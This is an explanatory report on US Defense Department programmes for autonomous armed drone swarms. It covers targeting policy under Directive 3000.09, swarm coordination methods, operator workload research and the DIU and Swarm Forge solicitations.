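# US Department of Defense programmes to increase autonomy in armed drone swarms

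## What a drone swarm is and which documents govern it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information and adjust to one another while they carry out a shared task. The US Department of Defense is paying for software that would let many armed drones work this way with less human direction. A person flying one drone by remote control makes most of its decisions, but no one can do that for fifty drones at once, so a swarm needs software to make some of them. Much of the dispute about these programmes is over which decisions the software should make.

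The Department of Defense became the "War Department" under the Trump administration, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* notes, and official papers now use both names. Hegseth (2026), the defence secretary, called it the "Department of War (Defense)" in written testimony to the Senate. It is also called "the Pentagon", after its headquarters building.

### Swarms, masses and one-way drones

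The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2023 report *Drone Swarm Technologies* describes swarms of three to several thousand drones that perform missions cooperatively with limited need for human attention and control.

The drones in a swarm can divide work among themselves without waiting for a person's instructions. Fifty drones flown towards an airfield by fifty pilots are a mass attack rather than a swarm. If the defenders shot down ten, the other forty would carry on as before, and nobody would cover the missing ten's targets unless the pilots reassigned them. In a swarm, the surviving drones would detect the losses and redistribute the remaining work themselves.

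GAO uses the term more loosely. It counts preprogrammed flight paths as one way of controlling a swarm, and its example of a simple application is the aerial light show, in which every drone follows a route planned in advance. GAO also wrote in 2023 that tracking and locating many drones in uncontrolled surroundings remained a significant challenge. In 2026 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, complained in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that people often invoke swarming with little understanding of what is possible today. A company or official that announces a "swarm" may therefore not mean drones that pass information to each other and change their behaviour because of it.

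Many of these drones are loitering munitions, also known as one-way attack drones. A loitering munition has a built-in warhead. It flies to an area and circles while an operator or its own sensors look for a target, then dives and explodes. Some one-way attack drones instead fly straight to fixed coordinates, so the two terms don't match exactly. An ordinary missile's target is usually chosen before launch, but a loitering munition's target can be chosen many minutes afterwards, and this delay makes it possible to hand the choice to software.

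### Autonomy, function by function

Operating an armed drone involves six functions: flying, navigating, searching, recognising, choosing a target and striking. Software can perform any of them while a person does the rest.

Flying means staying level and holding height, which autopilots have done for decades. Navigating means reaching the right place and avoiding obstacles. Navigation becomes a military problem when an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, each drone could adjust its flight path after losing that link, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Operators still picked the final target groups on their screens.

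Searching means deciding where to point the sensors and, in a swarm, which drone covers which patch of ground. Recognising means turning a camera image into a label such as "tank" or "radar truck". Choosing a target is a separate step, in which a person or a program decides which of the objects in view to attack. Striking covers the timing, the final dive and the corrections needed to follow a moving vehicle. On earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, operators did most of the piloting and gave up control only for the final dive, though the munition's guidance could pursue a selected target even after the data link failed.

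The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator chooses the targets. Under its glossary, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Software in such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

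Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "more autonomy" unless the speaker names the function. A contractor could automate five out of six functions, and an official could still truthfully say that people choose the targets. The functions also depend on one another. An operator who chooses from a shortlist made by recognition software will never see what the software left out, and may have little means of checking what it included.

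The hardware does not determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American weapons company, markets its Altius 600 and 700 drones as able to recognise and track targets and to hunt in coordinated teams under a single operator. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. If both descriptions are right, a person chooses the target largely because of procedure and system settings, and a commander or a software update could shift that choice to the drones without anyone building a new aircraft. Just Security says more generally that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

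### From finding a target to striking it

Officers call the sequence that ends in a strike the "kill chain". The usual American version has six steps. Take a swarm of loitering munitions that a commander has sent after a mobile missile launcher:

1. Find. The drones divide a valley between them and search it until one camera picks up a vehicle.
2. Fix. A second drone looks from another angle, and the two views together give an exact position and a firmer identification.
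3. Track. At least one drone keeps the vehicle in view as it moves.
4. Target. A person or the software decides whether to attack and with which munition, taking account of what else the blast would hit.
5. Engage. One munition dives.
6. Assess. Another drone films the result. If the launcher has survived, the sequence starts again from wherever it broke down.

With a person "in the loop", the sequence stops before step five until an operator approves. With a person "on the loop", the software proceeds by itself while an operator watches and can call off the attack. With a person "out of the loop", the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without supervision. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" with what the directive terms an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, a drone built in the early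 1990s to detect and destroy radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can also select and engage targets without an operator, reportedly with no radio link.

If jamming cuts the link or the operator is busy with another screen, a weapon with a human "in the loop" does not strike, because it needs approval first. A weapon with a human "on the loop" strikes unless the operator vetoes it or its designers have made it break off when contact fails. Supervision from "on the loop" therefore depends on a working link and enough time to use it, and both become less likely as one person watches more drones.

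The three phrases describe the last steps of the chain and can mislead readers about the earlier ones. Even when nobody is in the loop at the end, a commander has decided to launch, drawn the boundary of the search area and accepted a description of what the weapon will attack. An operator in the loop may approve several strikes at once, because the directive allows the operator to select a single target or a specific group of targets.

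None of this loop vocabulary comes from the directive. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not specify how much judgment is required or when. In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was describing the department's practice, not a rule in the directive.

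### Which documents bind and which only announce

Seven kinds of document come up in any account of these programmes, and their force differs a great deal.

| Document | Who issues it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and settled practice | Binds the United States and its forces | The duty to distinguish military targets from civilians |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Binds executive agencies until a president changes or withdraws it | NSPM-11, on AI in national security |
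| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Binds every part of the department until its leaders revise it | Directive 3000.09 |
| Joint doctrine | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Guides commanders, who may depart from it when circumstances demand | The April 2026 targeting doctrine |
| Strategy memo | The secretary of defense | Binds subordinates where it gives orders; otherwise states aims | The January 2026 AI strategy |
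| Solicitation | A buying office | Invites companies to make offers | A call for swarm software |
| Budget request | The president | Asks Congress for money | The fiscal 2027 request |

The law of war takes precedence over the department's own policies. Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must follow that law, and department lawyers must review each weapon for compliance.

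The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to the government, gives the "Secretary of War" 90 days to issue an update to DOD Directive 3000.09. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. A closing clause says the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so a campaign group could not sue over a missed deadline on the basis of the memorandum alone. No updated directive is publicly known as of early December 2026, though the department may have written one without announcing it.

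Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the department, including the military services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations). It covers only armed systems, so it does not apply to an unarmed scout drone, even one that finds the target an armed drone then attacks. Just Security raises a related concern that a policy built around the individual "weapon system" may fit weapons badly as they become parts of a larger connected network.

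Joint doctrine ranks below the directive, which requires the chairman to publish doctrine that complies with it. The 2026 targeting doctrine is an unclassified document that Bloomberg reviewed but the Pentagon has not published. According to NDTV, its chapter on the future includes the statement that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This reflects where planners think warfare is heading, but it does not approve any weapon, and the directive's approval rules still apply.

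Strategy memos, solicitations and budget requests are better evidence of what the department wants than of what it has. Hegseth's AI strategy was a memo to senior leaders. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. A solicitation goes further and sets out what companies should offer. The Defense Innovation Unit, the department's technology-buying office, runs "selection competitions", according to its *Autonomous Warfare*. A company that enters commits to nothing until it signs a contract, and even then the software may not work.

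The largest figure cited, about $54 billion, is the administration's fiscal 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that took over the Pentagon's main drone-buying effort. Congress would have to approve the money. The group had previously received roughly $226 million, according to *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

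Speeches are the least binding. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), to be led by a four-star officer and given "service-like authorities", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command does not exist yet. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date. The Vietnamese article *Mỹ chuẩn bị lập bộ tư lệnh chuyên về drone và robot*, on Báo Mới, reports a target of before 1 October 2027 and notes that the full structure still requires work with Congress.

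### Chronology

- 21 November 2012: The department issues the original Directive 3000.09.
- October 2016: Three US Navy jets release 103 small Perdix drones in a swarm test over California.
- 25 January 2023: A revised directive takes effect; it "does not radically change" the 2012 policy, in the view of Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).
- August 2023: The Pentagon announces Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.
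- Late 2025: DAWG takes over Replicator's work.
- January 2026: Hegseth issues the AI strategy that includes Swarm Forge.
- April 2026: The Pentagon approves a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which orders an update of Directive 3000.09.
- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announces AUTOWARCOM.

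## How drones in a swarm share out work and how many one person can supervise

A swarm needs a way to decide which drone does which job, and to reassign jobs when a drone breaks down or something new turns up. The three basic arrangements are a central planner, a leader with followers, and agreement among the drones themselves. They differ most in what happens when radio links fail.

### Planner, leader or agreement

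Suppose a rescue team sends eight drones to search a forest for a missing hiker.

With a central planner, every drone reports its position, battery level and findings to one computer, usually on the ground. The computer divides up the forest and assigns each drone a piece. Because it has all the reports, it can look for the division that suits the whole group, and a person can check the plan in one place. But every report and order has to cross the link to that computer, so the drones get no new work if the link fails.

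Planning can also be slow. A computer can quickly match hundreds of drones to hundreds of areas if each drone takes one area, but planning takes longer when some jobs have to wait for others or need several machines at once. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial optimisation program needed more than ten minutes to assign 15 linked subtasks to five robots.

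With a leader, one drone follows the search route and the other seven keep a set distance from it, so the group sweeps the forest in a line. The followers need little computing power, but they repeat the leader's mistakes. If the leader's navigation is faulty, all eight drones go to the wrong valley. If the leader crashes, the others need a rule for choosing a successor.

With distributed agreement, each drone keeps its own copy of the map and exchanges messages with the others, and they all apply the same rule until their answers match. One common version works like an auction, in which each drone announces how long it would take to cover an area and the best offer wins. The group can lose any single drone and carry on, but the method adds radio traffic. If every drone talks to every other, eight drones form 28 pairs and 103 drones form 5,253. Designers can let drones talk only to their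 neighbours, but messages then take several hops to reach the whole group, and in the meantime two drones may both claim the same area.

The Pentagon presented its Perdix test of October 2016 as a swarm of this leaderless kind. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the small drone, and the institute's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013. In the test, three F/A-18 jets released 103 of them over China Lake, California. According to the Department of Defense, the drones made collective decisions, changed formation and adjusted to gaps in the group. William Roper, whose office ran the test, said the swarm "has no leader" because every Perdix communicated with every other. He also said humans would always be in the loop in the networks the department had in mind.

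The department confirmed in its announcement that the drones, made entirely of commercial components, could withstand ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. It gave no figures for how often the group reached a good decision or how long that took. The test is therefore better evidence about launching a hundred small drones than about how well they make decisions as a group.

### Two drones and two search areas

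This example shows why the drones need to communicate. Two drones have two areas to search, and the table shows how many minutes each drone would take to reach each area.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 |

Assigning the shortest flight first can increase the total flight time. Under that rule, A flies 2 minutes to area 1, which leaves B with an 8-minute flight to area 2, for a total of 10 minutes. If A goes to area 2 and B to area 1, each flies for 3 minutes. The total falls to 6 minutes, and the drones reach both areas within 3 minutes rather than 8.

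The second plan is better because A loses only one minute by taking its second choice, while B saves five. A simple auction that gives each task to the lowest bidder would not choose it. The drones do better if they also compare how much each would lose by taking its second choice.

However, A or a planner can work out that A should go to area 2 only by using B's figures as well as A's. If the radio link fails before the drones exchange figures, each drone will go to area 1 because it is closer. That choice is reasonable given the figures each drone has, but it leaves area 2 unsearched.

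An enemy can cause this failure deliberately by jamming the radio. If the planner is on the ground, jamming the link to it stops all replanning, and the drones can only wait, return to base or continue with their last orders. This gives designers a strong reason to move the planning on board. Two drones a few hundred metres apart may still receive each other's signals when neither can receive those from a distant base.

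If the jamming cuts that link too, onboard software keeps the drones working but can't tell A what B is doing. A designer can add a default, such as "if the link drops, A takes area 2", but it fails if B crashes on the way to area 1, because A won't find out. Onboard decisions make a swarm harder to stop but restore only part of the coordination the radio provided.

### CODE and flight without a link

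The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tackled this problem in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. Most military drones at the time needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, with many analysts supporting them, according to DARPA's *CODE*. A drone that lost its link reverted to its last programmed mission. CODE's software was supposed to let a group of existing aircraft share information and revise the plan among themselves.

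DARPA (2018) reported that teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon made the early flights at China Lake. The software controlled the direction, height, speed and sensors of RQ-23 Tigershark drones. Later in 2018 the agency held three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. At first, a human commander set the objectives and supervised. The testers then cut off the aircraft's communications and satellite navigation for long periods, and the group carried on with the plan without live human direction.

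The aircraft located and engaged targets, including ones that appeared unexpectedly, behind a simulated air defence system, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). The engineering argument for onboard decisions applies to attacking as well as searching.

In the final demonstration in February 2019, the team flew six Tigersharks alongside up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs, with virtual targets and threats. DARPA (2019) announced that the aircraft had met their objectives with communications down, but gave no scores. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the agency had in mind. The Navy's aviation command was to take over the software that year.

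### Six seconds a decision

Under CODE, one operator could command several aircraft. The number depends on how often each aircraft needs a decision from the operator. If 20 drones each need one every two minutes, the operator has six seconds per decision.

In those six seconds, the operator has to read the request, look at the picture, decide and press a button. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that people may need up to seven seconds to return to an interrupted task, so one question from a colleague can take up the time available for a whole decision. Six seconds is also only an average, and requests arrive together when a gust of wind or a burst of jamming affects many drones at once.

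An operator who needs 30 seconds to review a request properly can handle four drones that each send one every two minutes. With 100 drones, each could send a request only once every 50 minutes.

Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle the "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long a person needs to attend to it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that a universal limit is impractical because the number varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that performance can fall substantially beyond about three robots, while other researchers report one person supervising a hundred. Both findings can hold because planning each robot's moves is a different job from giving a group a general instruction.

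Designers can raise fan-out by reducing how often the drones need the operator's input, which leaves more to the software, or by helping the operator answer faster. Faster answers bring a problem that psychologists call automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's suggestion even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. They may also miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

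If software labels vehicles in camera images and gets 99 out of 100 right, an operator who confirms one label every six seconds sees 600 an hour, six of them wrong. The operator's job is to catch those six, but after several hundred correct labels, pressing "confirm" becomes a habit, and a reasonable one, since the label is nearly always right. Overload makes errors harder to catch, and *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) adds that people can take a long time to regain their understanding of a situation after an interruption.

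In six seconds, a person can notice that a picture plainly contradicts its label or that a drone has left its area. That is too little time to watch who comes and goes at a place, compare a second source, or find out why the software picked one object over another. The operator's judgement is more useful for deciding where and how long to search, which findings a person must see, and when to call all the drones back, because these decisions cover the whole group and allow minutes of thought.

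### OFFSET and the hundred-vehicle swarm

The main field evidence on large swarms comes from another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), which began in 2017. It aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a system, and DARPA tested them in six field experiments. The two companies together brought more than 300 vehicles to the last experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

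Raytheon's system relied heavily on a central planner. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and chose a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle worked out its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist who worked on the project, compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play. The commander could still select vehicles one by one, but this took much longer.

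In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard Raytheon's two commanders worked at Fort Campbell. Each commander wore a microphone to record speech and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. Roughly every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score, on which 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as too little to do. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

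The researchers answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Across twelve shifts they obtained 12,181 usable scores, of which 377 reached overload. They report this as 3.2%, although those counts give 3.1%. With one score every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

Some periods were worse than the average. On 16 November, when official visitors came to watch, the commander tried to get 91 real vehicles moving at once, and 16% of the scores in about the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds and came the next day, while the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting its software. During another failure, one commander kept giving orders although position reports were at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," he said afterwards. He felt most overloaded when he couldn't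 trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles and had to choose them himself.

So the number of vehicles mattered less than whether the automation worked. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots supervising drones for the delivery company Wing, is consistent with this. Workload estimates never came near the overload threshold and barely differed between the three trials. A swarm under attack, however, would often have broken links and lost vehicles.

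"One person, a hundred robots" somewhat overstates what the OFFSET study showed. Both commanders had helped to build the system. Four of the twelve shifts used only simulated vehicles, and others mixed real and simulated ones. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that a single Raytheon operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, but Adams and colleagues list only one shift with that many real vehicles, and it had two commanders. Watching the display was a large part of the job, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an older model of a person supervising one drone.

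The commander also had help from other people, who changed batteries, monitored safety and said what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles around an OFFSET swarm, including a "swarm health engineer", and distinguishes the commander, who plans the mission, from the operator, who controls the robots.

For armed drones, the most important limitation is that the robots at Fort Campbell had an easy recognition task. DARPA had put up printed square codes to stand for civilians, enemies and bombs, and a vehicle that read a code could look up what it meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes and might add to the commander's workload. Their results show that trained people can direct a large swarm around a town, but not that one person can check a hundred machines' judgements about who is a civilian.

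### Changing swarms and commands in ordinary language

In a more recent study of swarms that grow or shrink, Hunt and colleagues showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their own workload. When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, reported workload tended to stay higher than the new size would explain. This effect disappeared when the size changed by eight drones, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew and rose when it shrank. An operator's workload may therefore fall less than expected as a swarm loses drones. The volunteers were members of the public doing a simple task online, and the researchers point out that software could do most such monitoring.

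Other teams want operators to give orders in ordinary speech or writing. Their systems turn these orders into plans using large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The resulting plans can read well but put the steps in an impossible order. Chen and colleagues deal with this by writing the mission's rules in formal logic, for example that no rescue starts until the fire is out, and restricting the model to plans that obey them. A separate program assigns the steps to robots and reassigns them as conditions change. In one simulated chemical plant fire, a drone searched for two minutes without finding a metal mesh to smother burning gas, so the system switched to water.

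In the largest simulation, one operator supervised 40 flying, walking and wheeled robots for 11 minutes while they worked through 41 tasks. In a separate comparison, the system completed 96% of tasks, against 76% for the best alternative. Systems in which the language model wrote every robot's actions directly completed less than 26%. Operators also intervened 77% less often than with the alternatives. The operator in the 11-minute simulation still made 140 inputs, an average of one every 4.7 seconds. Some were probably quick taps, but the most common kind was identifying or checking what the robots had seen, which is where automation bias causes harm.

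*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that a language-model system cut average mission time by 64% compared with operators who wrote the code by hand, which is a slow method. The researchers still found human oversight indispensable when conditions changed. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turned one written instruction into a mission for up to five drones and gave the operator a simple formula for how long it would take, which helps in deciding how many to send. The researchers ran 255 simulated missions with no human participants, so they present the system's benefits for operators as untested hypotheses.

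## What the swarm software programmes ask for

In July 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for two kinds of software to go with the drones the Pentagon was buying under Replicator. One kind would coordinate drones of different types, and the other would keep them connected.

### Autonomous Collaborative Teaming and ORIENT

DIU called the coordination software Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT). According to *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*, a notice on the trade site ExecutiveGov, the software had to manage missions and communications, set priorities, and combine the targets that various sensors detect into a single track. DIU also wanted screens where people could plan missions for hundreds of vehicles and work with the data as it arrived.

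The way software combines target reports into tracks affects what a swarm attacks. Suppose three drones film the same lorry from three sides and report three lorries. The software compares positions, times and directions of travel to identify them as one. If it fails to merge the reports, the swarm may send three munitions after a single lorry. If it merges reports too readily, it may treat an army lorry and the ambulance behind it as one vehicle and label both "army lorry". An operator who sees only the merged track cannot easily notice the mistake.

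The networking software was ORIENT (Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology). *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea* (DiNardo, 2024) reported that DIU wanted to connect hundreds or even thousands of autonomous weapon systems across great distances for the Navy's Pacific Fleet. DIU's later announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, describes joining long-distance links to local "mesh" networks, in which drones relay each other's messages.

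ORIENT concerns the links between drones and does not choose targets. It may still matter a good deal for human control, because an operator can't veto an action without a working link. ACT's makers prepared for the links to fail. Anduril's version is meant to coordinate thousands of craft without communications or satellite navigation, according to the company statement in ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024).

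In November 2024 DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero for ACT from 165 proposals by 132 companies. For ORIENT it chose Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI from 130 proposals by 119 companies. According to Army Technology, L3Harris was to supply a user interface, develop collaborative autonomy and act as systems integrator. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that DIU disclosed neither the contracts' value nor a timetable.

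DIU bought the software separately from the drones, which complicates testing. Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of DIU, said the software would have to go into "all manner of hardware systems", some of which might also need changes. She also called DIU's short testing schedule a challenge, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). DIU planned demonstrations, but no results are publicly known. Swarm Aero (2026) announced that a single operator had used its software to direct several air and sea craft in live-fire missions at a Navy exercise. The announcement is promotional, and the software may not be the ACT prototype.

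DIU's stated purpose was to improve the swarms' "lethality and efficiency". Neither ExecutiveGov's notice nor the passages that DefenseScoop quotes from DIU mention human judgement over the use of force. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific and is a likely user, discussed it on the day of the announcement. He said he would want a unit's defences "on full auto" against incoming ballistic missiles. In a complex attack on an enemy system, he would want to proceed "very circumspectly, because you're taking lives", Defense One reported. Paparo was giving his own view of how to use such systems, and DIU did not make it a requirement for the software.

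### The orchestrator challenge

By January 2026 DIU, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) had also offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", a program that would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into machine commands for a swarm. It has to work with any make of vehicle in the air, on the ground or on the water. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted any service member to be able to use it, without needing a specially trained pilot for each vehicle.

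Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said in the announcement *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) that the aim was for commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus or programming behaviours. He also said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

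A commander might say, "Watch both bridges until dark, stay away from the hospital, and report armoured vehicles first." The orchestrator has to find the bridges and the hospital on a map, pick drones with enough battery and send them out. It also has to fill in details the commander didn't specify, such as how many metres the drones must keep from the hospital. A menu would have required the commander to enter that distance, but with a plain-language order the software sets it, and the commander may not learn what it is unless the software reads its plan back.

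The contest has five phases, according to Manson's Bloomberg report *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. The first involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The Pentagon says later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination".

Neither phrase makes clear who chooses the target. Drones that send each other a tank's location are sharing target information, and even a semi-autonomous weapon may track potential targets. "Launch to termination" could mean a whole flight from take-off to landing, or a one-way drone's flight up to the explosion. On the second reading, the orchestrator would stay involved through the strike, and it would matter greatly whether it had to stop for approval. Manson gives no further detail on this.

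Several people familiar with the contest told Manson that generative AI, such as a large language model, should only translate orders, not control how the drones behave. They worried about software turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. Translating and controlling are hard to separate in practice, because translating an order can mean supplying details it leaves out, such as the distance from the hospital.

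DIU runs the contest in rounds, or "sprints", and drops any company that fails one. Selected companies had to be ready for the first tests within ten days, according to Breaking Defense. Unnamed sources told Manson that the few chosen included SpaceX, its subsidiary xAI, and Applied Intuition with support from OpenAI. Google also won a place but withdrew in February, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

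Evaluators test the entries live and consider whether each one reduces the operator's workload and can handle different kinds of vehicle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. A program could do well on both criteria while leaving the operator knowing less about what the drones are doing. ExecutiveGov does not list Donovan's "clear understanding" among the criteria, though the evaluators may be measuring it too.

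The sprints were due to take six months, so they should have ended in the summer. In November 2026 the department said the effort was moving forward and it would publish the results once the competition ended. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works for the office that now oversees all the department's unmanned systems, said the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Jamison (2026), in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*, wrote that it would work "while preserving human oversight", but those words are not in DIU's announcement. None of these officials has said publicly which decisions the operator must make.

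### Swarm Forge in the AI strategy

Hegseth signed his AI strategy on 12 January 2026, the day before DIU opened the orchestrator challenge. The strategy set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
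| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through changing pressure instead of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial generative AI models for all the department's staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for administrative work |

The department's release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes Swarm Forge as a "competitive mechanism". The description doesn't mention drones or swarms, except in the name. A shorter official summary, *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, does list "AI-powered swarms" among the strategy's aims.

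The release does not mention human judgement. Hegseth emphasised speed. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that his memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements, though GovCIO Media reports no such waiver.

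Four days before Hegseth signed the memo, the military staged a demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that one operator commanded three types of armed first-person-view drone and struck targets almost simultaneously. A pilot normally flies this kind of drone by watching video from its camera. The official called the demonstration the first "kinetic" drone swarm on US soil, meaning the first to carry out physical strikes. The drone software company Auterion said the three drones destroyed three separate targets, according to Defense and Munitions. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, called the model of one pilot for each drone "obsolete".

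The demonstration is decent evidence that one person can direct several strikes at once. It is weaker evidence that the drones can reassign work among themselves, because there was a drone for every target and neither account describes one drone taking over from another.

### The Swarm Forge solicitation

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office then asked companies for short proposals by 17 April 2026. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Officials there wrote that the United States lacked "the inventory and the doctrine" for massed, coordinated, low-cost robots, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*. They wanted complete "swarm packages" of aircraft, mission software, coordination logic, controls and tactics, ready to pass to combat units within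 90 days.

Each swarm had to fly at least four aircraft at once. Officials also wanted command and autonomy software from several vendors to work together, and a single vendor offering four different models would not meet that aim. AI agents would assign roles to the drones, control would be decentralised, and the drones would have to keep navigating and communicating under jamming.

Officials applied the solicitation's phrase "end-to-end autonomous completion" to missions that included surveillance and targeting under the "Find, Fix, Finish" concept. This is a shorter version of the kill chain, in which "finish" usually means to kill or capture. Read literally, the phrase means that the swarm would also carry out the strike autonomously.

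Officials wrote that the swarm should need "minimal operator intervention" but would remain under "meaningful human command". The second phrase differs from both the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 and the "meaningful human control" that many states and campaigners want. Command can be looser than control, as when a general commands an artillery battery without deciding where each shell lands. Similarly, an officer who orders a swarm to destroy the launchers in a valley could be said to command it even if software picks every launcher. DefenseScoop quotes no definition of the phrase, which could also describe an arrangement in which an operator approves each strike.

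In the solicitation, officials also asked for software that recognises several classes of target, with "dynamic operator control", and for "in-field learning" that could adjust "confidence thresholds and classification types" during a mission.

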